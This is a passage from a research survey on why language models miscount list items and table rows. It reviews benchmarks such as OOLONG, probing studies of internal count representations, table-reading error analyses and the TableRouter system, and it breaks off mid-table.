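All three transformers scored perfectly on the first task up to 50 items, but even the best of them failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences. Perfect scores within the trained range therefore did not mean that a model had learned a rule that extended to longer sequences. Rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares, helped with one kind of counting and hurt with another. The transformer that used it did best on the first task and worst on the second.

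Older recurrent networks, including the LSTM, read one item at a time and update a stored state, which suits counting because each new item can add one to the total. They also succeeded with a single layer, although the simple network fell slightly short on selective counting. S4, Mamba and RWKV are newer recurrent designs that allow parallel training, which Chang and Bisk suspect makes their state updates less flexible. None of the three could count beyond its training length on every task. On counting modulo 10, where the count returns to 0 after every tenth item, Mamba and RWKV scored below 17% beyond that length. Results also varied between runs. On the first task, Mamba's best run scored 97.5%, but its median was 51.7%.

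These models are tiny and were trained on little except counting exercises. A large language model is trained on far more numbers and lists, so the experiment does not predict its limit.

### Cities, chemicals and phone numbers

A counting procedure should give the same result for lists of the same length, whatever they contain. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tested this with lists of cities, chemicals, people's names, addresses, phone numbers and symbols such as emojis. Each list contained one kind of item, without duplicates, separated by vertical bars. The lengths fell into ranges such as 7 to 17, 85 to 115 and 550 to 650 items, with 20 lists of each kind in each range.

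The main measure is the gap in accuracy between the kind of list a model counted best and the kind it counted worst. The gap was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2, so the paper's headline figure of over 40% describes only o3. Because there were so few lists of each kind, the two smallest gaps could be largely due to chance.

Several controls tested other explanations for the gap:

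- **Tagging.** The models might not recognise where one item ends and the next begins. All except o3 were better at copying out a list with a tag around each item than at counting it. When the experimenters supplied the tags themselves, the gaps for o3 and Claude hardly changed, while DeepSeek's fell from 14 points to 2.5.
- **Equal tokens.** A chemical name averages 41 tokens and a city about 3. When all lists had similar numbers of tokens, every model's gap was still above 25 points, and for all but o3 it had grown. But 1,000 tokens hold only about 24 chemicals, against some 300 cities, so these lists differed greatly in how many items the model had to count.
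- **Shuffled tokens.** Shuffling the tokens within each item destroys most of its meaning but leaves the number of items the same. This changed accuracy substantially, especially for the strongest of the three models tested. When the question named the separator, however, shuffling made little difference.

The last result weakens the paper's claim that meaning determines accuracy. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest in an appendix that accuracy may depend on the items' tokens rather than their meaning. The tagging test is more convincing because it shows that strong models can identify every item in a list and still count some kinds of item better than others.

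In another test, the models could run Python code before submitting a count. Accuracy rose, but the gap also widened. The list was part of the prompt, so a model that used Python first had to copy the items into its code. A database query on a stored table does not require this copying.

### Counting labels in long texts

In all these tests, the prompt makes plain what to count. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which the model first has to work out which items qualify. The first of its two parts, Oolong-synth, joins many short texts from existing classification datasets and gives each a date and a user number. A question might be how many of the messages are spam. The prompt doesn't mark which ones are, so the model has to label each message itself and then count the ones it labeled spam.

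The questions come in three types, all of which depend on these inferred labels. Counting questions cover the whole collection, such as which label is most frequent or how many texts have a given label. User questions cover only the texts from certain users. Timeline questions compare labels before and after a date, or between months or years. In SQL, the user and timeline questions would need a filter on the user or date column as well as a count.

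Labelling the texts in Oolong is meant to be easy. Before building the test, Bertsch and colleagues removed every text that two weaker models both misclassified, which was less than 1% of each dataset. The collections range from about 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 400 test questions at each length. A numerical answer earns partial credit of 0.75 to the power of its error, so a count that is off by 1 scores 0.75 and one off by 5 scores 0.24. Scores on Oolong are therefore higher than the share of exactly correct answers.

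The second part, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of a live Dungeons & Dragons show. Its questions are about dice rolls and spells that fans had tallied by hand. The transcripts run from 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens.

Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens, partly because some never gave an answer. At 256,000 tokens of Oolong-synth, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. GPT-5 therefore got about 37% of all the questions right, and GPT-5.2 about 17%. Gemini 3 Pro ran out of output tokens while still reasoning on 45% of the questions at that length.

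More recent scores come from an October 2026 paper on managing long inputs, *Trained Agentic Context Management* by Sandlund (2026). It compares GPT-5.4 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller open model, and with a version of Qwen that Sandlund trained to divide up the text. That version reads small sections, hands other sections to copies of itself and combines their tallies, so that no copy handles more than 8,000 tokens. The scores are for Oolong-synth:

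| Length in tokens | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.6, trained to divide | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.8% | 53.6% | 60.6% | 22.6% |
| 20,000 | 66.6% | 55.8% | 54.0% | 22.5% |
| 40,000 | 60.0% | 38.8% | 53.5% | 18.4% |
| 80,000 | 53.9% | – | 56.1% | 18.1% |
| 160,000 | 55.6% | – | 46.4% | 19.1% |
| 320,000 | 47.9% | – | 47.0% | 16.1% |

Each length had only 30 questions, so one question changes a score by about three percentage points and the smaller differences mean little. GPT-5.4's decline from 72% to 48% is large enough to take seriously, and it begins at lengths far below the model's limit of a million tokens.

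On counting questions alone, the version trained to divide the text scored 45% at 10,000 tokens and 40% at 320,000. Doing so nearly removed the effect of length but did not make the counts accurate. Sandlund attributes the remaining errors to mistakes in labelling the texts and merging the tallies.

Bertsch and colleagues separated labelling from counting by giving four models the same texts with the correct label next to each one. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The gain did not consistently grow with input length, as it would have if labelling mistakes had accumulated. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the relevant texts and counting them.

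### From lists to tables

With the labels supplied, Oolong-synth resembles a table. Each entry has a date, a user, a text and a label, and a question about users filters on one field and counts another. The small gain from supplying the labels is therefore the most direct evidence here that models would also struggle to count rows in a long table, even if every cell were easy to interpret.

The other tests resemble tables less, because a list has no columns and no conditions that combine them. A test on a list of cities cannot show whether a model matches "home" and "win" within the same row, or whether a wrong total comes from misreading a column or from miscounting.

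Table rows also differ from each other, which could make them easier to count than identical letters. Dai and Fan gave Claude Sonnet 5 a starting number and a series of additions and subtractions to apply in order. With reasoning on, it made no errors on series of up to 320 steps, although it could count only 89 identical letters. Each step was a separate line that the model could refer to in its reasoning, as it can with the rows of a table.

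Conditions, by contrast, make counting harder. When Dai and Fan mixed the letter to be counted with other symbols, the six open models, answering directly, got 10 to 48% right, even though the counts were far below their limits for identical items. A table question usually involves both distinct rows and a condition, so a model that can count 94 identical letters may fail on a table of 40 rows, or may succeed on one of 300 if it writes out its reasoning.

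## What is inside a model when it miscounts

A model that reports 7 matching rows when there are 9 may never have computed 9, or it may have computed 9 but failed to carry it through to its answer. The two failures look the same in the output, but only the second leaves a correct count inside the model. Studies of short lists point to the second failure. On long lists, the evidence points to the first, because the probes that Dai and Fan trained could no longer read exact counts once a model had passed its limit.

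### From a stored count to a printed digit

At the end of each forward pass, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of the model's final activation vector and the token's stored vector, which is a row of the output layer. If the software always picks the most likely token, it picks the one with the highest score. To produce the answer "3", the token "3" must then score higher than "2", "4" and every other token, including words, spaces and punctuation marks. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has about 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

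Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gave this model paragraphs that mentioned cats along with similar animals such as dogs, and asked it for the number of cats. Linear probes recovered the count with an *R*² above 0.99 in most layers. One probe read the second layer's activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model generates its answer. Its rounded output was the right count, from 1 to 9, for 96.0% of new prompts. But even when Garcia compared only the model's scores for the nine digits, the right digit scored highest in just 13.7% of cases, compared with 11% for guessing.

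Garcia's explanation is geometric. A dot product is large when two vectors point in similar directions, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine between the probes' count directions and the output rows for numbers was at most 0.032 in absolute value at any layer and 0.016 on average, about what random directions give. By comparison, a probe for the token that the model was about to output reached 0.115. Garcia concludes that the model stores the count in a direction that has little effect on the output layer.

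Garcia tested this idea by changing the model in two ways. The first change retrained only the nine output rows for the digits 1 to 9. The second used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small additions to them. Garcia applied LoRA to attention's query weights, which help determine which tokens receive attention, and its value weights, which help determine what information attention copies from them.

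| Change to Qwen3-8B | Best-scoring digit is right | Free generation is right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| nine digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| attention weights adapted | 96.0% | 83.1% |

Retraining the rows helps the model pick the right digit but doesn't make it output a digit. In free generation the model can start with anything, such as "Let's see", and the ranking of the digits doesn't matter when a word has the top score. In a test limited to eight tokens, the unmodified model nearly always wrote a digit somewhere, while the retrained one never did, so the retraining seems to have made digits less likely to get the top score. When Garcia blocked every token except the digits, the retrained model got 59.2% right. Adapting attention changes the activations that reach the output layer at every step, and the improvement from doing so carried over to free generation.

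The 83.1% averages five training runs on counting animals, counting characters and adding, while the 7.2% baseline covers only counting animals. On that task alone, the adapted models scored between 94.5% and 97.0%.

The unmodified model's baseline score on the same kind of question ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on how Garcia formatted the prompt and how many tokens the model could write. In a chat format with room for several steps, it reached 91%. On more natural prompts, such as a short account of animals seen in a park, it reached 88.7%. The model therefore fails severely only when it has to answer immediately in a format that doesn't suit it.

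The natural prompts also weaken the geometric explanation. Garcia found the same near-zero cosines on them (0.015), although the model answered most of them correctly. Qwen3-8B has 34 layers after the second in which it can move the count into a direction that the output layer uses, so an early right angle need not be a fault. It is also unclear whether attention is the place to intervene. With one training run each, adapting the feed-forward blocks gave 96.0% in free generation, against 63.5% for the query and value weights. All these adaptations trained on counting examples, so some of the gain may come from newly learned counting rather than better use of a count that was already there.

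The models Garcia tested have at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the counts are single digits. The result also doesn't extend fully to other kinds of aggregation. When the passage listed boxes with numbers on them and the question asked for the largest number, Qwen3-8B always answered 1, and the best probe was right on only 40% of 90 test prompts. Much of the information about the maximum was therefore missing or in a form that a linear probe could not read.

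### The same lists, different mistakes

If all models miscounted because of the same weakness, such as attention spread too thinly, they should make similar mistakes. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested this in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* by giving seven open models the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt asked the model to count the items in a bracketed list of 3 to 15 items and return only an integer. The lists contained common words, rare words, foreign words in one or several languages, or random strings.

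Qwen 2.5 32B was much worse at odd lengths than at even ones. For lists of common words, the table shows the model's results and those of a linear probe on its last layer.

| Items in the list | Model correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 93% |
| 11 | 5% | 85% |
| 12 | 75% | 75% |
| 13 | 25% | 85% |
| 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 93% |

It usually answered 12 for a list of 11 and 14 for a list of 15. Across all kinds of list, four of the seven models were 24 to 40 percentage points more accurate at lengths 10, 12 and 14 than at 11, 13 and 15. Among the others, Llama 3.1 70B almost always gave too low a number when it was wrong, OLMo 2 32B tended to answer with a few mid-range numbers such as 8, 9 and 11, and the largest Qwen model showed only a weak bias toward even numbers. The pattern can also differ within a family, as Gemma 2 9B doesn't share the bias of Gemma 2 27B.

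Tokenization does not explain these errors. A list of 15 random strings has about four times as many tokens as a list of 15 common words, yet every model counted the random strings better, by 7 to 24 points. Random strings are easier to tell apart, which may have outweighed any harm from the extra tokens.

Some of the preference for even numbers comes from training. The Qwen models already had it before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, and it grew during that stage. For the 32B model, the gap on common words rose from 47 to 77 points. Ait Hou and colleagues searched OLMo's training data for a source of the model's most frequent wrong numbers but did not find one.

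When a model miscounted a list, the last-layer probe still recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of cases. A probe trained on shuffled labels was right in about 7%, and always guessing the most common count would have been right in 11 to 26%. Another probe, trained to read the wrong number the model was about to give, succeeded in only 40 to 76% of the same cases. The true count was therefore easier to read than the model's answer, most clearly for Qwen and less so for Llama and OLMo, whose wrong answers are more predictable.

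The logit lens can show when the wrong digit takes over. It applies the output layer to the activations of an earlier layer to find which token would win if the model stopped there. On odd-length lists that the two smaller Qwen models and Gemma 27B got wrong, the correct second digit was ahead in the middle layers, but the wrong one overtook it in the late layers. This suggested that multiplying the output of one late feed-forward block by −0.5 might reverse the switch.

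The change corrected 20% of the odd-length errors in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. Two models can therefore make the same kind of mistake without sharing a cause that the same change can repair. Even in Qwen 32B, the change broke 182 answers and corrected only 84.

Ait Hou and colleagues tried a much simpler change on three models, instructing them to list the items before giving the number. Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B then reached 97 to 100% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which writes out its reasoning by default but was not given such an instruction, still showed the even-odd gap and counted only 45% of the common-word lists correctly.

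Late feed-forward blocks also contribute to miscounts when the items are identical. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Sohan Venkatesh asked five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to count ten repetitions of "apple" separated by spaces. Three failed, and each always gave the same wrong number. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, although a probe read the true count from nearly every layer with an *R*² above 0.99. The logit lens showed the model's top-ranked number changing from 12 to 8 at the feed-forward block of layer 14 of 16.

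The details support a weaker claim than Venkatesh's interpretation that the block overwrites a correct count. Blocks like this one affect which wrong number appears, but removing them doesn't reliably produce the right one. Before the block, the top digit was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 items, so the output layer would already have given a wrong answer for most of those lengths. With the block's output set to zero, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 items, and its answer for lists of 12 and 15 changed from 8 to 16. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing a late block's output with its average brought the answer closer to the correct count, but lists of 10, 12 and 15 remained wrong.

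The separator also affected the count. Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 when spaces separated the ten words, but 10 when commas, line breaks or vertical bars did. Text tables normally contain such marks, so this failure may be rarer in them.

### What a probe can prove

The case for a hidden count rests largely on high *R*² values, but their meaning depends on the range of the counts. *R*² is the share of the variance that the probe's estimates explain:

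*R*² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true counts).

If the counts from 1 to 9 are equally common, their variance is 6.7. An *R*² of 0.99 then leaves a typical error of about 0.26, so rounding usually gives the exact count. If the counts from 1 to 150 are equally common, the variance is 1,875, and the same *R*² leaves a typical error of more than 4.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, contains a good estimate of the number of characters in a line, not an exact tally. A linear probe fitted the count almost perfectly, but when Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier with one output for each count from 1 to 150, its typical error was 5 characters.

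The model also represents its estimate along a curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each of the 150 counts and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variance. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart with vectors of about the same length, whereas a straight line with 150 distinguishable positions would require some very long vectors. A probe that outputs one number projects this curve onto a line and loses some detail.

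A probe can therefore fail even when the count is present in the model's activations. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen 32B's activations for lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It was never right, and its average estimate stayed near 9.9 at every length. When they instead trained on all lengths but one, the probe was right more than 70% of the time on the omitted length, for omitted lengths of 11 to 14. The activations contained the count, but a probe trained only on shorter lists could not recover it. The same problem may affect Dai and Fan's probes. The type of probe also matters. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), which studied models that count objects in images, found that probes with a single numerical output failed where linear probes with one output per count succeeded, especially in later layers.

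A probe can also succeed without reading a count of items. In Venkatesh's experiment, each probe for repeated words had only 13 training prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15, and the prompts differed only in the number of repetitions. In the common-word lists that Ait Hou and colleagues used for their probes, nearly every word is a single token, so the number of items fixes the length of the prompt. A probe that read the position of the last token would do equally well in both cases. Garcia's passages provide better evidence, since their length and the number of distracting animals varied independently of the count. This matters for tables because the length of the text is closely tied to the total number of rows but not to the number of home wins.

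Suppose a linear probe reads the right count from the final layer. *RepProbe* (2026), which studies how video models count repeated actions, points out that the output layer is also linear and works on the same activations, so the probe has no more capacity than the output layer. With suitable weights, the output layer could therefore have produced the right count. But the probe's weights are trained on labelled counts, while the output layer's weights have to serve the whole vocabulary.

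Testing whether the model uses what a probe has found requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one count for another, and also removed the main dimensions that carry the count. The removal made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

A high *R*² does not guarantee that pushing activations along a probe's direction will change the model's count as intended. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with records scattered through a long text. Their probes estimated the number of records so far with an *R*² of 0.91 in Qwen3-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. They then pushed the activations along the probe's direction on ten prompts with three records each. Gemma's answers never changed. In the layers where Qwen responded most, a push towards a higher count changed seven answers, but six of those went from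 3 to 2. Either the models did not use this direction, or a push along a straight line cannot change a count that is represented along a curve.

### Larger counts in longer texts

Shan and colleagues inserted between 1 and 20 records, each giving a city's audit score, into essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. They asked twelve open models, or pairs of models, to count the records, both directly and after thinking. When the models answered directly, their median accuracy in the shortest texts was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20.

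When a model answers directly, some of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, spread their attention over all the records at once. Shan and colleagues call this broad retrieval. They measured the spread with

exp(−Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ),

where *p*ⱼ is the share of the attention on records that goes to record *j*. The result is 10 if ten records receive equal shares, and 1 if a single record receives everything. The 32 Qwen heads with the highest scores for broad retrieval covered 81% of the records on this measure, or about eight out of ten. These heads affect the answer. Switching them off changed the count by an average of 54.5% of its true value, against 4% for random heads in the same layers.

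The information they collect is imprecise. At 10,000 tokens, the separation between neighbouring counts in Qwen's activations, relative to the noise, was about eight times smaller for counts of 8 to 10 than for counts of 1 to 3. Gemma showed a similar decline. This happens mainly because the average activations for neighbouring counts move closer together as the count rises. The proofs about averaging predict such a loss, but Shan and colleagues did not establish that averaging caused it.

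These findings seem to conflict with Garcia's, even though both studies used Qwen3-8B and similar counts. A probe read the exact count in 96% of Garcia's short passages. In the 10,000-token texts, a classifier at the answer position identified only 67% of counts from 1 to 10 in Qwen and 58% in Gemma. Part of the gap may come from the methods, since Garcia trained a regression on 800 prompts, while Shan and colleagues had 200 and assigned each activation to the count with the nearest average activation. Still, the poorer separation at higher counts is consistent with the count itself becoming blurred.

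Both accounts can be right for the same model at different problem sizes. For a list of 11 words, the last layer often contains a usable count that the model fails to output. With more items, or items spread through a long text, the count is already imprecise before the model outputs a digit, so repairing the output layer could not restore it. The studies do not show at what size the first failure is replaced by the second. Finding out would require probes trained on counts beyond a model's limit, in texts where the count cannot be inferred from the length.

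### What changes when the model lists the records

Thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all the counts and lengths up to 20,000 tokens. While thinking, the models usually listed the records one by one, and their attention changed accordingly. In one example, just before Qwen wrote the next record, a single head placed about 90% of the attention it gave to records on that record. Shan and colleagues call this targeted retrieval.

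The activations were also easier to tell apart. On 10,000-token texts with ten records, a classifier identified an item's position in the list in 98% of cases from the activations for the items Qwen wrote, compared with 46% from those for the records in the prompt when Qwen answered directly. The comparison somewhat favours thinking because it includes only complete, correct, numbered lists, and the numbers may have helped the classifier.

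Interventions on lists without numbers address that weakness. Shan and colleagues replaced the activations for one written item with those from the next item. If the model uses these activations to keep its place, it should then skip a record. Qwen skipped one in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when an item kept its own activations. After most of these skips, the models continued in order from the new place. But the transplanted activations also contain the name of the city, so the models may have continued from that city rather than from a running count.

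Once the list is complete, the final answer depends on the list, not the original text. Erasing the activations for the records in the prompt left Qwen's accuracy at 97% and Gemma's at 70%. Erasing the activations for the written list reduced accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. This fits the theory of written steps.

A small experiment suggests that the difference can arise from training alone. Shan and colleagues trained two identical four-layer transformers to count certain letters in a scrambled text. The one trained to write out each occurrence before answering reached 95% accuracy, while the one trained to answer directly stalled at 21%. They ran each version only once.

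Listing replaces one large estimate with many small steps, and each step can fail. If the model misses each of *N* records with probability γ, independently of the others, it gets the count right with probability

(1 − γ)^*N*.

For direct answers, Shan and colleagues assume instead that the model's estimate contains random noise that grows in proportion to the count. The answer is right if the noise is smaller than one half. The table works out both formulas for chosen error rates:

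| Records | Direct answer, noise of 10% of the count | Listing, γ = 1% | Listing, γ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 97% | 86% |
| 10 | 38% | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 20% | 82% | 36% |

When *Nγ* is small, the formula for listing is close to 1 − *Nγ*, so doubling the number of records roughly doubles the errors.

The formula for listing fits the median accuracies well. When Shan and colleagues left out one count at a time and predicted it from the rest, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 15.2 for the direct-answer formula. But they estimated γ from the final answers without observing the individual misses, so the fit doesn't show that the steps fail independently.

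The rate also rises with the length of the text, and a trend fitted to short texts did not predict the results on long ones. For Qwen3-32B, the best forecast from texts of up to 20,000 tokens typically missed the accuracy at 25,000 to 100,000 tokens by 44 points. At 100,000 tokens with a single record to find, the model was right in 22 of 30 direct answers but in only 14 of 30 after thinking. In 12 of the 16 failures after thinking, it reached its 4,096-token limit without answering, usually because it kept repeating phrases.

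## Experiments on how models read tables

To count rows in a table, a model first has to find the right cells. Suppose a model answers that the club won one home match instead of two. The software may have cut the table off after Derby to save space, so the Stoke row never reached the model. Or the model may have received the whole table but taken Stoke's result from the Derby row above, which shows a draw. It may also have identified the Leeds and Stoke wins correctly and still answered 1. A missing row, a misread row and a counting error all produce the same answer here, so researchers can tell them apart only by controlling what the model receives or by checking its written steps.

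### Finding a place in a table

The simplest reading tests ask for a table's dimensions or for the contents of a numbered row. Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, set such tasks on tables from five existing datasets, which they presented both as text and as images. These are two models' scores on images made from Markdown tables:

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Count the columns | 98.9% | 99.7% |
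| Count the rows | 91.3% | 1.9% |
| Return a column by its number | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Return a row by its number | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Cell lookup with row and column numbers | 3.0% | 1.3% |

The lowest scores exaggerate the models' weakness. The prompt told the models to leave out the header and to number rows and columns from 0, so a model that counts the header as a row is wrong every time. Gemini's near-zero score for counting rows looks like the result of this kind of constant error. When Ahsan and colleagues removed these two instructions from the prompt, GPT-5.2's score rose by 53 points on one lookup task and fell by 84 points on finding the first cell. Scores were generally higher when the models received the tables as text, but retrieving rows and looking up cells remained the hardest tasks.

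Ordinary questions rarely refer to a row by number. *NeedleInATable* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared questions that describe a cell with questions that give its row and column numbers. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found 68.3% of cells from descriptions such as "What is the result on 20 August 1960" but 26.0% from row and column numbers. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, found 81.0% and 65.9%, respectively. Models can match the words of a question to a header and a row label without tracking how many rows came before. Table shape also mattered. *MMTU* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.81 for retrieving a planted fact from tables with 50 rows and 5 columns, against 0.43 with 5 rows and 50 columns.

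Row order still affects what newer models find in a table, even when it has no bearing on the answer. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to list the rows whose faulty values could affect the answer to a question, and varied where those rows appeared in the table. GPT-5 Mini found all of them in 43.9% of trials when they were in a block near the top and in 60.6% when the block was near the bottom. Qwen Plus's rate rose from 61.1% to 72.8%, and MiniMax-M2.5's from 47.8% to 59.4%. Spreading the rows out instead of keeping them close together, without changing their average position, lowered the rate by 8 to 16 percentage points.

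The models only had to name the rows, so mistakes in combining rows cannot explain these differences. But a faulty value is harder to recognise than a home win, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary conditions.

### Misread and skipped rows

A model can make data referencing errors even when every row is in the prompt. Yang and colleagues divide these into incorrect citations, which include invented values, and omissions, such as a row missing from a list that should cover the whole table.

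In one example from Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to count the first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It listed 19 rows, leaving out the sixteenth, and answered 16 instead of 17. It had counted its own list correctly, so the error came entirely from reading the table. The model then checked its work several times, numbering the rows from 1 and later from 0, but skipped the same row each time. Yang and colleagues observed that models often repeat such a mistake because they rely on their own earlier text more than on the table.

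The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge to detect errors in thousands of responses. They split long responses wherever the model had written "Wait", a common sign that it was reconsidering, and had the judge compare each piece with the table. They also gave the judge the correct answer to the question, because a fluent response could otherwise mislead it. For example, one model credited the Soviet Union with 7 silver medals, a number from the gold column, and the judge caught this error only when it had the correct answer.

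The models have 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, counting for Llama 4 Scout only those it uses for each token. The table gives their results on WikiTableQuestions.

| Model | Correct answers | Responses with a referencing error | Wrong answers with a referencing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58% | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 16% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 14% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43% | 18% | 24% |
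| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76% | 19% | 52% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 46% | 67% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 60% | 38% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56% | 46% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 6% | 16% |

The last column roughly shows how many wrong answers misreading could explain. The judge found no referencing error in two thirds of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, so those must have another cause, such as faulty arithmetic or a misunderstood question. Misreading could explain most of Llama 4 Scout's wrong answers.

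More accurate answers do not always come with fewer referencing errors. Table-R1-Zero-7B is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with further training on table questions, which raised accuracy from 43% to 76% but left the share of responses with a referencing error about the same. Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit or miscite anything lowered its error rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%. The rate also depends on the material, and was 33.6% on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports.

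If misreading causes wrong answers, catching it should raise accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this by using the judge as a critic in two ways. In the first, the model wrote eight responses to each question, and the critic kept those with the fewest referencing errors. This raised the accuracy of Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench, another set of table questions, from 55.2% to 65.9%. In the second, called rejection sampling, the model rewrote each piece of its response until the critic accepted it or the attempts ran out. This raised the same model's accuracy from 54.8% to 66.7%, a gain of about 12 points and the largest in the study. Qwen3-8B gained only 1.8 points on WikiTableQuestions.

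In both cases, the critic had the correct answers, which may have helped it steer the model towards them. A system in ordinary use would not have those answers. Yang and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to work without them. With rejection sampling, this critic raised the accuracy of Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench by 6.9 points and cut the share of responses with a referencing error from 47% to 32%. The model stayed the same, so it could avoid many of these errors on another attempt.

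### Attention to cells across the layers

When a model misreads a cell, its attention is often misplaced. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang and colleagues analysed 16 open models on 2,000 questions and claims about tables. They measured the entropy of attention within the table, which is low when a few cells receive most of the attention.

The entropy changed in a similar way across the layers of most models. Attention covered the table broadly in the early layers, then narrowed to a few cells in the middle layers. When asked which nation had won the most gold medals, Llama 3.1 8B focused on the cell "China" and the header "Gold" in layer 14 of 32. In the late layers, attention spread out again, while the table's contribution to the model's activations grew.

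Wang and colleagues then blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points in the five models tested. Blocking the last quarter lowered accuracy by only 6.5 points for TAMA, a Llama model with extra training on tables, but the Qwen models' accuracy fell sharply whichever quarter was blocked. These results show that models need access to the table in the early layers, but not that focusing on particular cells produces the answer, because the test blocked all cells at once.

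The evidence linking attention on particular cells to correct answers is correlational. Wang and colleagues took 200 lookup questions and checked whether the correct cell was among the 20 that received the most attention in the middle layers. When it was, Llama 3.1 8B answered 65.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5 7B answered 71.2%, so attending to the right cell did not guarantee a correct answer. When the models answered wrongly, the correct cell was missing from the 20 in 53% of cases for Llama and 74% for Qwen. These figures do not apply directly to aggregation, because a count has no single answer cell.

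Attention also agrees only loosely with people's judgments of which cells matter. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *From Table to Cell*, using 1,600 tables with human-checked labels. They measured the chance that a relevant cell receives more attention than an irrelevant one, so guessing would score 0.5. Qwen3-8B scored 0.62, and its score varied considerably when they shuffled the rows. LLaDA-8B scored 0.68 and varied about half as much. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right, so each token can attend to later rows as well as earlier ones.

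A table's format affected the models' attention more than their accuracy. HTML spread attention over more tokens in the early layers than Markdown did, probably because of its many tags. But Wang and colleagues found that internal representations of the two formats became more alike in deeper layers. In most models, the difference in accuracy between the formats was too small to distinguish from chance.

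Written reasoning made a larger difference. On Markdown tables, it raised accuracy over direct answering by 4 to 5 points in the general-purpose models and by 11 to 13 points in two models trained on tables. The models' middle and late layers also attended more to the table during reasoning, but at the final answer they attended to it slightly less than in direct answering. Wang and colleagues suggest that by then the model draws on its own reasoning, much as the models that Shan and colleagues tested relied on their written lists.

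### When only part of the table reaches the model

Long tables are difficult even for models that can take them as input. GPT-4o scored 28.9% on long structured tables in *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025). Many systems therefore give the model only some of the rows, which can be enough to look up a value but not to compute an average.

*TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a table of 48,213 car listings and a question about the average price of Toyotas made after 2015. The table contains 1,284 such cars, but a prompt of 2,000 tokens has room for only a fraction of them. Even if every row in the prompt is relevant, the average price in those rows may differ from the average for all 1,284 cars.

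For each question, TableRouter prepares a short text by one of two routes and passes it to an unmodified language model in a single call. On the computation route, fixed rules pick out the conditions and the column that the question mentions. Ordinary software then computes counts, sums, averages and similar statistics over all matching rows of the full table. The model receives up to 600 tokens of results, with a few supporting rows if they fit. On the coverage route, the model receives up to 2,000 tokens of relevant rows and summaries of whole columns.

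The system uses the computation route if the question contains a cue such as "how many" or "average" and at least one computed statistic matches the question's wording. It skips this route for tables with at most 60 rows that fit in 600 tokens and gives the model the whole table, as it would with the six-row match table. If that table had 6,000 rows, the model would instead receive a line with the number of rows in which the venue is "home" and the result is "win".

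Bolourani and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of questions about large tables. TQA-Bench consists of lookups, while BirdQA-R and DataBench include many questions that need computation. They compared TableRouter with six other ways of shortening a table, such as keeping only the first 24,000 tokens or retrieving rows by keyword. Each cell gives the best of those six, followed by TableRouter:

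| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
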